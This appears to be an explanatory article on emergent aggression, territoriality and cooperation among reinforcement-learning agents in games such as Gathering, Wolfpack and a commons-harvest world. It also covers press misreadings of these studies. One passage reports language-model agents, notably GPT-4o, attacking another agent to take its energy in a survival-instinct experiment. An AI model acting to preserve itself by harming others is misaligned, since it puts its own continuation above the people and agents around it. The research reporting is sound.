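# Emergent aggression and coalition formation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

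## What are these experiments, and what counts as aggression or a coalition in them?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn in a shared environment, usually a game or a simple simulated world. Each agent tries actions and comes to repeat those that bring more reward, a number that the designers attach to events such as picking up an apple or scoring a goal. When several agents learn at once, each one's actions affect the rewards the others receive, and the agents sometimes develop behaviour that nobody programmed, which researchers call emergent. Some agents learn to attack rivals or guard territory. More rarely, two of them learn to act together against a third.

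These experiments bear on the old question of whether aggression needs an evolved drive or examples to copy. Most of the agents have no evolutionary history, and many have never had access to any record of human behaviour. How far the results answer this question depends on what the designers built into the agents' world and what they counted as aggression.

### A training run from start to finish

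*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of nine multi-agent games. One of them, Clean Up, shows the usual procedure. Seven agents share a grid with an orchard and a river. Each agent sees only an 11-by-11 window of squares and earns 1 point for every apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river, and above a certain level it stops apples from growing. Agents can clean the river, but they earn nothing directly for doing so.

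Each agent chooses its actions based on what it observes, using a learned rule called a policy. The policy is a neural network whose settings start as random numbers, so the agents wander aimlessly at first. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the world resets. The software runs 256 copies of the game in parallel and, after each batch, adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. Training lasts 300 million steps, or about 300,000 episodes. Guo and colleagues used one network for all seven agents for speed, and separate networks gave almost identical learning curves.

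When each agent received only its own reward, the average return (the total reward over an episode) was zero, and the count of cleaned river tiles was about 9. When all seven received one common reward, the return rose to about 970 and the count to about 110. Cleaning takes up an agent's time and helps the other six as much as itself, so agents trained on separate rewards mostly did not learn to do it. The tile count shows this reason for the group's failure, which the return alone would not.

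Such runs have become much faster. On a single graphics processor, Guo and colleagues could train agents for a billion steps in their simpler games in under three hours. They estimated that the same number of steps would take 150 to 1,300 hours with earlier software.

### How the agents learn

The mathematical model of a shared world like this is a Markov game. It has a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment. Each agent has a set of possible actions, an observation function that gives it a partial view of the state, and its own reward function. A transition rule takes the current state and the joint action (all the agents' actions together) and gives the probability of each possible next state. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the process as a loop. Each agent picks an action based on its own past observations and actions, the environment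 moves to a new state, and each agent receives a new observation and a reward, which it can learn from.

The agent learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Clean Up and several of the classic experiments set γ to 0.99, which gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps. At that setting, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. The horizon matters for aggression because driving off a rival takes time now, and any reward comes later.

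Most of the experiments use independent learners, which each learn from their own reward and treat the other agents as part of the environment. This lets researchers apply any single-agent method unchanged. But the result of an action depends on the other agents' policies, which are also changing, so the environment each agent faces keeps shifting. Murphy points out that this kind of learning may never converge. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) openly accepted this limitation in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Their agents do not reason about what the others are learning. The aim was to describe which social effects a given learning rule produces, and they did not claim that the rule is the best way to play.

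In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. This suits symmetric zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the others' loss. In chess, one network can play both sides if the program swaps the two sets of pieces in its input. Murphy notes that when both players see the whole position, as in chess, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single player can gain by changing its own. When information is hidden or the players' interests partly agree, self-play can cycle through strategies and leave policies with weaknesses that an opponent can learn to exploit. One common remedy is to train a population of agents. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 simulated soccer players and drew four at random for each two-against-two match.

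### Greed and fear in numbers

Many of the experiments on aggression use mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The most studied of these are social dilemmas, where mutual cooperation beats mutual defection and yet each agent is tempted or afraid into defecting. In the two-player version each player either cooperates or defects, and four payoffs describe the game:

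- R, the reward each player gets when both cooperate
- P, the punishment each gets when both defect
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator

Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if in addition T > R (greed) or P > S (fear) or both. The condition 2R > T + S means that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Some researchers drop it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, for example, reserve it for what they call strict dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the definition with three standard games:

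| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting scores 1 point more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would do better by cooperating, at 3 each. In Chicken, defecting is the better choice only against a cooperator, since two defectors get nothing. In the Stag Hunt, a player who is sure its partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too, and the only reason to defect is the risk that the partner will. "Greed" and "fear" are names for the two differences in the table. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states that the terms imply no feeling or thought, and the same applies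 to learning agents.

Agents in a simulated world move, turn and pick things up, so cooperation or defection is a property of an agent's whole policy over hundreds of steps, not of a single action. Leibo and colleagues therefore train many policies, sort them into cooperative and defecting ones by observed behaviour, play them against each other in every combination, and enter the average discounted returns as R, P, S and T. If those values satisfy the inequalities, the world is a sequential social dilemma. For larger groups, Guo and colleagues compare the payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. A game shows fear if defecting gives a higher payoff when few of the others cooperate, and greed if it does so when many cooperate. Clean Up shows greed because apples grow only if at least three agents clean the river, and once enough are cleaning, an agent that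 only eats does better than one that cleans.

### Where the harm comes from

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side wins, the other loses, so any agent that learns to play well learns to make its opponent worse off. That harm is therefore expected. The interesting questions are how the agent does it and whether its methods go beyond what the designers had in mind.

In other environments, harming a rival earns no reward but can bring an advantage later. In Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples, an agent can tag its rival by hitting it with a beam that removes it from the game for a fixed time. Tagging earns neither player a reward, and its only possible benefit is that the remaining agent has the apples to itself for a while. Agents that learn to tag anyway have learned a connection between attacking and eating that isn't written into the reward function. This makes competition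 over food a better test than a zero-sum game of whether aggression can arise without a drive towards it.

Harm can also be a side effect. In Coins, another game in the suite by Guo and colleagues, two players are each assigned a colour and collect coins of both colours. Any coin gives its collector 1 point, but a coin in the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. Agents trained on their own rewards collect many coins in the other player's colour, and the average return is 39, compared with 164 under a common reward. Over-harvesting harms others in much the same way. In Commons Harvest, an apple regrows with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three others remain nearby, and 0.001 if only one does. The probability is zero if none remain, so an agent that takes the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everyone.

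A simple way to tell a side effect from an attack is to ask whether the behaviour would still earn reward if the other agent were absent. A lone player in Coins would still collect coins of either colour, so the harm this does to another player is a side effect. A lone player in Gathering would have no use for the beam, so firing it at another player is an attack. Studies that report "selfish" or "antisocial" behaviour often include both kinds, though side effects are weak evidence of aggression.

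### Aggression as a count

Aggression here means behaviour that lowers another agent's reward or removes it from play, measured by how often it occurs. The definition does not imply anger or intent. Taken literally, it also covers the coin-taker, which is one reason to check how a particular study measured aggression.

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues counted how often an agent fired its beam and divided by the time both agents were in play. Without that division, an agent that kept its rival out of the game for long stretches might have looked peaceful because it had few occasions to fire. They used a rate rather than a yes-or-no label because cooperativeness comes in degrees in a world with many steps. They still needed two classes of policy to compute the four payoffs, so they set two thresholds. A policy below the lower threshold counts as cooperative, one above the upper threshold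 counts as defecting, and one in between counts as neither.

Anyone can repeat a behavioural count and use it to compare worlds that differ in a single setting, without guessing what goes on inside a network. But a beam fired at empty ground counts the same as one aimed at a rival. Guo and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured restraint in Commons Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. Some agents trained to be altruistic scored very well because they had stopped eating altogether. A behavioural count is most convincing when a paper reports the rewards next to it.

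### Teams and coalitions

A coalition, or alliance, is two or more agents that keep acting together in ways that harm an outsider, even though a member could gain by switching sides. The last condition matters most because without it, any well-coordinated team would qualify.

In the soccer game of Liu and colleagues, players at first moved randomly, then learned to chase the ball, and later took account of where the others were. They learned to coordinate by competing, but the designers fixed the teams for each match, so no player could switch sides. Wolfpack, a game by Leibo and colleagues, also has fixed sides. Two "wolves" chase a prey, and both receive a reward if both are close by at the capture. The wolves can fail to cooperate, but neither can side with the prey. Hughes and colleagues point out that agents in fixed teams have to coordinate but don't have to form teams.

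A coalition can form only in a game with at least three players who are free to choose. In a three-player zero-sum game, two players can form one because they can gain together what the third loses. Each of the two may still do better by betraying the other, which Hughes and colleagues call an alliance dilemma. In 2020, they described learning to form lasting, adaptable alliances without human data as an open problem.

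### What "without human data" means

An agent trained from scratch starts from random settings and learns without recordings or texts of human behaviour. This excludes Cicero, which reached human level at the negotiation game Diplomacy, because it learned its first policy by imitating human games and only then improved through self-play. It also excludes agents built on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Researchers now put these agents into social dilemmas too, as in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), where they have to work out the hidden rules of unfamiliar games. If such an agent turns on its neighbour, it may be drawing on human stories about doing so. Writers do not use the term "from scratch" consistently. Murphy describes a later Diplomacy agent as needing no human data, although it is based on a language model and so is not trained from scratch in the strict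 sense.

Even when behavior is emergent in the strict sense, people design the world, the list of actions, the rewards, the discount factor and the size of the network. Liu and colleagues added small "shaping" rewards to help their soccer players get started, and let an automatic process adjust the weights of those rewards according to match results. They also switched off physical contact between players, so no amount of training could have produced a violent tackle or any other foul. In Gathering, by contrast, researchers included the beam among the eight actions available to every agent from the first step, though nobody showed the agents how or when to use it.

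## Why do learning agents attack each other when food is scarce?

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built a game called Gathering to test whether conflict would emerge from learning when food was short. Agents earn no points for firing their beams, but pairs of agents trained in the game learned to fire them anyway. How often they fired depended on how fast the apples grew back.

### The game and the learners

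An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. The beam travels straight ahead of the agent, and two hits remove a rival. Besides firing the beam, an agent can step in one of four directions, turn left or right, or stand still.

At every step, each agent receives an image of the squares up to 15 ahead of it and 10 to either side. Its own body appears in blue and its opponent's in red. A neural network called a deep Q-network turns this image into eight numbers, one for each action. Each number, written Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as it can. Each agent has its own small network, with two hidden layers of 32 units.

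Most of the time, an agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With probability ε it picks one of the eight at random, which lets it stumble on things it would not otherwise try. During training, ε fell steadily from 1 to 0.1. After a step that brings reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ in the new situation. The agent applies this rule to steps drawn at random from a store of its recent experience.

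Under this rule, a shot can become valuable even though it earns no reward itself. An agent that happens to tag its rival is alone with the apples for a while and collects more than usual, so its estimates for being alone rise. The term γ max Q(s′, a′) then passes part of that value back to the shot that removed the rival. Later corrections pass it further back, to the first hit and to the turn that lined up the shot. Whether firing the beam gets a higher estimate than walking to the next apple depends on how much being alone is worth.

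Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. Between training runs, Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to respawn, which controls how plentiful food is, and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game.

### What scarcity and removal time did

Agents fired their beams more often when apples grew back slowly and when tagged rivals were removed for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's beam use changed later, it almost always increased. Leibo and colleagues reported the rates only in plots, so the direction of both effects is clearer than their size.

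They called the removal time "conflict-cost", which describes it from the victim's side. A longer removal gives the attacker more time to collect food without its rival, which is presumably why it led to more firing.

The comparison is between separately trained pairs of agents, with each pair trained at one fixed food respawn time. It does not show agents turning hostile as food runs out during a game, although Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* described it that way.

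### When an attack pays: an illustration

A small calculation shows why food supply should matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the experiment.

Suppose the map produces f apples per step, one agent can harvest at most h apples per step, and two agents at peace share the apples equally. To attack, an agent spends k steps aiming, during which it collects nothing. The shot always succeeds and removes the rival for N steps.

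When food is scarce (f is at most h), one agent can eat everything that grows. An agent that attacks loses f/2 apples per step for the k steps it spends aiming, then gains an extra f/2 per step for the N steps its rival is away. Its net gain is (f/2)(N − k), which is positive whenever the rival is away for longer than the attacker spends aiming.

If food is plentiful (f is at least 2h), both agents already harvest as fast as they can, so an attacker gains nothing by removing its rival and loses the hk apples it could have collected while aiming. If f is between h and 2h, removing the rival raises the attacker's harvest rate from f/2 to h, so the net gain is (h − f/2)N − (f/2)k.

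Take h = 0.5, k = 10 and N = 25. The removal time of 25 steps is the one used in a related game with a shared, exhaustible stock of apples, from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Over the 35 steps of aiming and removal, the attacker's harvest compares with a peaceful agent's as follows:

| Apples per step (f) | Harvest at peace | Harvest with an attack | Gain from attacking |
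|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 12.5 | +3.75 |
| 0.8 | 14.0 | 12.5 | −1.5 |
| 2.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 | −5.0 |

With these numbers, an agent gains from attacking only when food appears at less than about 0.71 apples per step. The gain in apples is largest at f = 0.5 and shrinks as food becomes scarcer, but it stays at 43% of the peaceful harvest for all f up to h. The gain also grows with removal time. At f = 0.2, a removal of 5 steps would turn the gain of 1.5 apples into a loss of 0.5, and a removal of 100 steps would raise it to 9.

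The calculation omits many factors, most importantly that the rival can shoot back. Accounting for that requires looking at pairs of policies.

### Gathering as a sequential social dilemma

A world is a sequential social dilemma if the payoffs between cooperative and defecting policies satisfy the social dilemma inequalities. To estimate those payoffs in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from pairs trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from pairs trained with scarce apples and long removals. For every combination of respawn time and removal time, they played policies from these groups against each other, one episode at a time, until the average rewards settled. They call each resulting table of R, P, S and T an empirical payoff matrix.

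Some combinations gave no dilemma. Most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Greed (T > R) reflects the temptation to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Fear (P > S) arose because two defectors typically took turns tagging each other, which gave each some time alone with the food. A cooperator paired with a defector never got that time.

In those worlds R is also greater than P, so two agents that fight earn less reward than two that leave each other alone. Each agent still learns to attack because attacking earns it more reward given how the other currently behaves.

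Later studies have kept the method but changed where the two kinds of policy come from. Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on a common reward and defectors on individual rewards, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. *OpenSocialJax* uses a language model for both roles, prompting it to care about the whole group as a cooperator and only about its own score as a defector. This version can show that a world contains a dilemma, but not that learners would come to defect on their own, because the researchers wrote the defection into the prompt.

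### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the learners while leaving the game alone. They varied three properties.

The first was the discount factor. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, and the illustration above shows why. At f = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, an agent loses 0.96 discounted apples by aiming and gains an extra 2.01 from the time it then spends alone, a net gain of about 1.05. At γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.65 and the gain only 0.32, so the agent does better to keep eating. When apples were very plentiful, even agents that gave more weight to future rewards did not learn to attack, because the apples came back faster than one agent could collect them and being alone brought no benefit.

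The second property was how much past experience each agent stored to learn from. Agents that stored a million steps attacked less than agents that stored the default 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store contains more of the other agent's behaviour, and that this helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

The third factor was the size of the neural network. Agents with larger networks attacked more. The researchers' explanation is that attacking is harder to learn than collecting apples. An agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track a moving target, turn to face it and hit it twice. An agent with a small network may never get good enough at this to benefit from attacking.

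In the illustration, aiming skill determines k, the number of steps an attack takes. At f = 0.2, a poor shot that needs 30 steps to remove a rival for 25 steps loses half an apple, while a good shot that needs 10 steps gains one and a half. The two agents are equally selfish and differ only in whether they can attack quickly enough to gain from it.

This explanation fits the results, but Leibo and colleagues offered it after seeing them. To test it directly, researchers could make aiming easy, for example with a very wide beam, and check whether small networks then attack as much as large ones. Leibo and colleagues don't report such a test, but they do report a second game in which cooperation is the harder skill.

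### Wolfpack and the claim that smarter AI is more aggressive

In Wolfpack, the two wolves are the learners. When one of them touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, and the reward is higher when both are there. The rationale is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two can defend it. Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the ratio of the joint-capture reward to the lone-capture reward. They measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone.

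A larger radius and a larger bonus both led to more joint captures. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. Some met first and then hunted as a pair, while others located the prey alone and waited for a partner before closing in. The empirical payoff matrices included Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three classic dilemmas.

Patience and memory had the same effects in Wolfpack as in Gathering. More patient wolves defected more, and wolves with a larger store of experience defected less. Network size had the opposite effect, and wolves with larger networks hunted together more often. A wolf can catch prey alone while ignoring its partner, but a joint capture requires coordination. So in each game, agents with larger networks were better at the behaviour that was harder to learn, which was attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack.

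This contrast was the paper's main argument for studying worlds with many steps. Many versions of both games reduce to the same Prisoner's Dilemma in a two-by-two payoff table, but the table omits how difficult each strategy is to learn.

Press coverage in February 2017 had a different emphasis. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* reported that the more intelligent a network is, the quicker it becomes aggressive when aggression is rewarded. In Fortune's *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, Morris (2017) concluded that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another" and presumably none about harming people. Both articles mentioned the Wolfpack result further down, but their conclusions didn't reflect it. Quartz also misreported 40 million steps as 40 million rounds of the game. Engadget's coverage was better, explaining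 both that aiming is complicated and that Wolfpack produced the opposite result.

The researchers were partly responsible for the misreading. Their paper says that the number of hidden units may be interpreted as the agents' "cognitive capacity", which is easily read as "smarter". But their blog post, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), says that a greater capacity for complex strategies may yield "either more or less cooperation", depending on the situation. In the two games, capacity makes difficult strategies available, and the rules of the world determine whether the difficult strategy is a hostile one. Morris is right that nothing in these agents holds them back from harm, since their reward is a count of apples, with no term for what happens to the other player.

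*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies crowding rather than attack, so it does not replicate Gathering, but it too finds no fixed link between sophistication and bad outcomes. AI agents in the study decide at each step whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing the resource's capacity or how many other agents there are. When the resource was scarce, giving the agents reinforcement learning and a mix of underlying models made dangerous overloads more common. Whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed depended on the ratio of capacity to population.

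### "Don't give your AIs guns"

Loukides (2017), in the O'Reilly article *Artificial intelligence*, argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the Gathering result. In his view, nobody should be surprised that an AI fires lasers in a game that allows it, and anyone who dislikes this should build software that can't shoot.

He is right that the designers supplied the weapon, so the experiment is no evidence that the agents could have invented one. The designers also decided that shooting carries no penalty and that a tagged rival leaves its apples behind. By contrast, in the version of Clean Up that Gallego (2026) describes in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, an agent that fires at another loses 1 point and the target loses 50. Designers can therefore raise or lower aggression considerably by changing such rules.

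The beam was available in every version of Gathering, including those where agents seldom learned to use it, so its presence cannot explain why agents attacked more in some versions than in others. The versions differed in how long food took to respawn and how long a hit agent was removed from play, and beam use varied with both. Loukides partly concedes this when he writes that, on DeepMind's evidence, a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy for winning. The result matters for whether aggression needs a drive of its own, because competition for food was enough to make these agents attack without any reward for harming others or any examples to copy.

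### Is firing the beam an attack?

The second objection is that the beam-use rate includes shots that hit nobody. Leibo and colleagues call it a proxy for the tendency to defect. With an exploration rate (ε) of 0.1 and eight possible actions, an agent fires at random on about 1 step in 80, whatever it has learned. This random firing is equally frequent in all worlds, so it cannot explain why agents fire more when food is scarce.

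Idle shots are a more serious worry. An agent waiting for apples to grow back has little else to do, so it loses nothing by firing into empty space. When apples are plentiful, it could have used that step to collect one. Beam use could then rise with scarcity simply because agents lose less by wasting a step.

The effect of removal time is evidence against idle firing as the explanation, because idle firing should not depend on how long a rival would stay away. This evidence is not conclusive, because the firing rate is the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. If the count included shots fired while the rival was out, longer removals would have raised the rate automatically.

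The payoff matrices are better evidence. Agents in Gathering earn reward only from apples. Where the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a peaceful policy earned less against an aggressive partner than against a peaceful one, and the aggressive policy earned more. The aggressive policies therefore left their rivals with less food. Leibo and colleagues also describe pairs of defectors taking turns tagging each other, so at least a good part of the firing hit its target. This makes it less likely that agents trained on scarce apples had merely become faster collectors.

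Counting hits would have settled the matter, and some later work does count them. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) reports the number of successful zaps in a simplified Clean Up. The total over a training run rose from about 3,300 to 12,000 when an agent that could switch to defection played against an ordinary learner. The study concludes that zapping had become a prominent form of defection for that agent, and the hit count supports this claim better than a count of shots would.

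### Does the scarcity effect hold up?

Researchers still use Gathering as a standard game, but they mostly use recent versions to study other questions. Guo and colleagues do not include it among their nine games. Two of their Commons Harvest maps let agents defend a room full of apples with a beam, but the study does not report the number of hits or compare worlds where apples are plentiful with worlds where they are scarce. The name is also confusing, because *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses "Gathering" for a game in which apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. Agents in that game can destroy the supply, which is impossible in the original.

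Gallego rebuilt the original rules for ten agents on a larger map. Apples return every 25 steps, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. A language model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a program that controls all ten agents. The model then receives the results and revises the program three times, so no network learns by trial and error. Attacks did not take over, even though the programs could call a ready-made function for targeting the beam, which largely removes the difficulty of aiming. When the model received measures such as equality along with the average reward, it wrote programs that divided the map into territories and used no aggression. When it received only the reward, it wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions.

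The two kinds of feedback led to almost the same harvest. Gemini's programs collected 4.59 apples per step with the extra measures and 4.58 without, against 1.29 for a hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires. All ten agents ran the same code and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so an attack could only move reward from one copy to another. The respawn time was fixed, as it is in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which also uses written programs and has four agents. Neither study can confirm or refute the scarcity effect in selfish learners.

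The closest thing to an independent check on agents trained from scratch is an older experiment that varied the number of agents instead of the amount of food. It used *MAgent* (2017), a platform for games with hundreds of agents, which includes a food game where trained agents first rush to eat and then try to kill any agent that comes close. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted that platform and placed either 230 or 630 agents around 160 pieces of food. On average over 100 games, about 1% of the agents died in the smaller group (227 of 230 survived), compared with 22% in the larger group (490 of 630 survived). In the larger group, agents near the food ran for it, while those further away started killing.

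The scarcity effect would predict this, but there are reasons for caution. Agents on a more crowded map also meet more often, which could lead to more killing regardless of food. All the agents used one policy, trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, so they were not independent learners. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a kill earned a reward or a small penalty. If it earned a reward, that would explain some of the killing without any effect of food.

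Experiments with language models have tested scarcity more directly. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy. The prompt described these options but set no goal.

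GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50% each. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller models never attacked, and one of the smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model, so small differences between models mean little. The results also don't support the idea that more capable models are more aggressive, since Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, never attacked.

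Unlike the agents in Gathering, these agents gained energy immediately from an attack, so they did not have to discover a delayed benefit. They had also learned from human writing. Presenting the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83.3% to 16.7%, although food was just as scarce. The evidence that scarcity leads to attacks among agents that learn only from their own reward therefore still comes mainly from the 2017 experiment.

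## What happens to a group whose members can drive each other away?

In Gathering, two agents fight over apples that always grow back, so they cannot damage the supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a commons game in which agents that eat too fast destroy their own food. As these agents learned to drive each other away, the group's total harvest rose, an effect nobody had designed.

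### The commons game

Apples grow back faster near other apples. The chance that an empty spot produces a new apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| More than 4 | 0.1 |

If agents take every apple in a patch, none grow back before the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. The agents are independent learners of the same kind as in Gathering. They can fire a beam that earns no reward but removes another agent for 25 steps with one hit. On a small map, a lone agent learned to leave enough apples unpicked to maintain the supply. Agents trained with this method can therefore learn restraint when nobody else can take the apples they leave.

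In a group, one agent's reward gives little idea of how the others are doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In symbols, E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's return and N the number of agents. It equals 1 if all returns are the same, and 1/12 if one of twelve agents gets everything.
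- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over a whole episode gives about 500, and a steady harvest that strips the map in 400 steps gives about 200.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, so every tag lowers it.

### Collapse and recovery

For about the first 900 episodes, learning did little harm. The agents wandered at random, then learned to head for dense patches, and apples remained plentiful throughout each episode. Firing the beam brought no benefit while food was abundant, so the agents mostly stopped using it and peace rose. Efficiency was near its peak.

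Then the agents became too good at collecting apples. At the worst point of the collapse, they ate every apple by about step 500 and collected less than half as many per episode as at the start of training, when they acted at random.

Recovery began at about episode 1,500. Agents learned that when few apples were left, tagging a rival kept it from taking them. Gradually, they began tagging each other even when apples were increasingly plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

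The total harvest rose because fewer agents were harvesting at once. If each of twelve agents took ten hits in an episode, for example, each would miss 250 of its 1,000 steps, and an average of nine agents would be harvesting at a time instead of twelve. Lighter harvesting speeds regrowth, because an empty spot with five apples nearby refills ten times as fast as one with two. Each agent was learning to tag others to get more apples for itself, not to protect the supply.

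A run with the beam disabled supports this explanation. Without tagging, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability was considerably lower. If the agents had recovered only by learning restraint, disabling the beam should have made little difference.

The agents fought more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues measured the returns for every mix of policies that tag and policies that don't. After 3,000 episodes of training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger whatever the others did, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to tag, even though the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

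The recovery also depends on how the agents learn. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts a policy using only its most recent experience, collapsed and did not recover, even with prolonged training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once greedy harvesting dominates, a PPO agent has nothing else to learn from, whereas a deep Q-network still learns from stored earlier experience. They did not test this explanation, but their result shows that agents with a beam do not always restore their commons.

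More fighting doesn't always mean more food, either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained agents with memory in Commons Harvest, a current version of the game. With longer training, one version of one learner collapsed into beam fights, while most of the others stayed near the level they had already reached.

Groups whose members cannot keep others away from food have a different problem. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) gave agents a crop that is more rewarding than wild plants but needs weeding, watering and sowing. Any agent can eat it. Groups of four learned to farm, but farming failed in groups of more than about five because some agents ate the crop without tending it. The limit rose to about ten when agents kept their positions from one episode to the next, perhaps because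 they stayed near the plants they had tended. The worlds and learners differ too much for a direct comparison with the commons game, but restraint and farming are both vulnerable because the agent that looks after food may not be the one that eats it.

### Territory and inequality

An agent that can keep others out does not have this problem. To test whether agents would learn to do this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a territory. Compared with the other eleven, it moved around a smaller part of the map and collected more apples, and it fired at agents that came in. It generally kept the apple stock in its territory healthy, but the others stripped the rest, which was most of the map.

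Economists would expect this, because an owner has a reason to leave apples on the tree if it will eat the later ones itself. The lone agent on the small map had the same reason. The experiment shows what an agent learns to do when the designers give it a monopoly on force, but it does not show that equally armed agents would settle on borders.

Perolat and colleagues studied agents with equal abilities by letting all twelve tag and varying the walls. On two maps, each region had a single entrance. A third map had extra entrances, and a fourth had no inner walls. Equality was lower on the maps where regions were easier to guard.

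The agents all had the same abilities, so timing determined which ones won. The first agent to learn how to exclude the others could take most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the single-entrance map with equally rich regions, but never did on the single-entrance map with a richer corner. On the two more open maps, an early lead brought no lasting advantage.

### Pecking orders among equals

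Luck can also decide which agent gives way. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), agents in a symmetrical layout had to reach their targets without colliding. One agent learned to go straight to its target while the other learned to wait. The agent that happened to find its target first became the one that went ahead.

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each agent has several such relationships. They trained 300 populations of six agents. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs and played one round of Chicken, choosing either "hawk" or "dove". Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove got −2. Each agent had its own network and saw only its opponent's ID number. Unlike tagging in the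 commons game, playing hawk brought an immediate reward if the other agent yielded, so the agents did not have to discover that aggression could benefit them.

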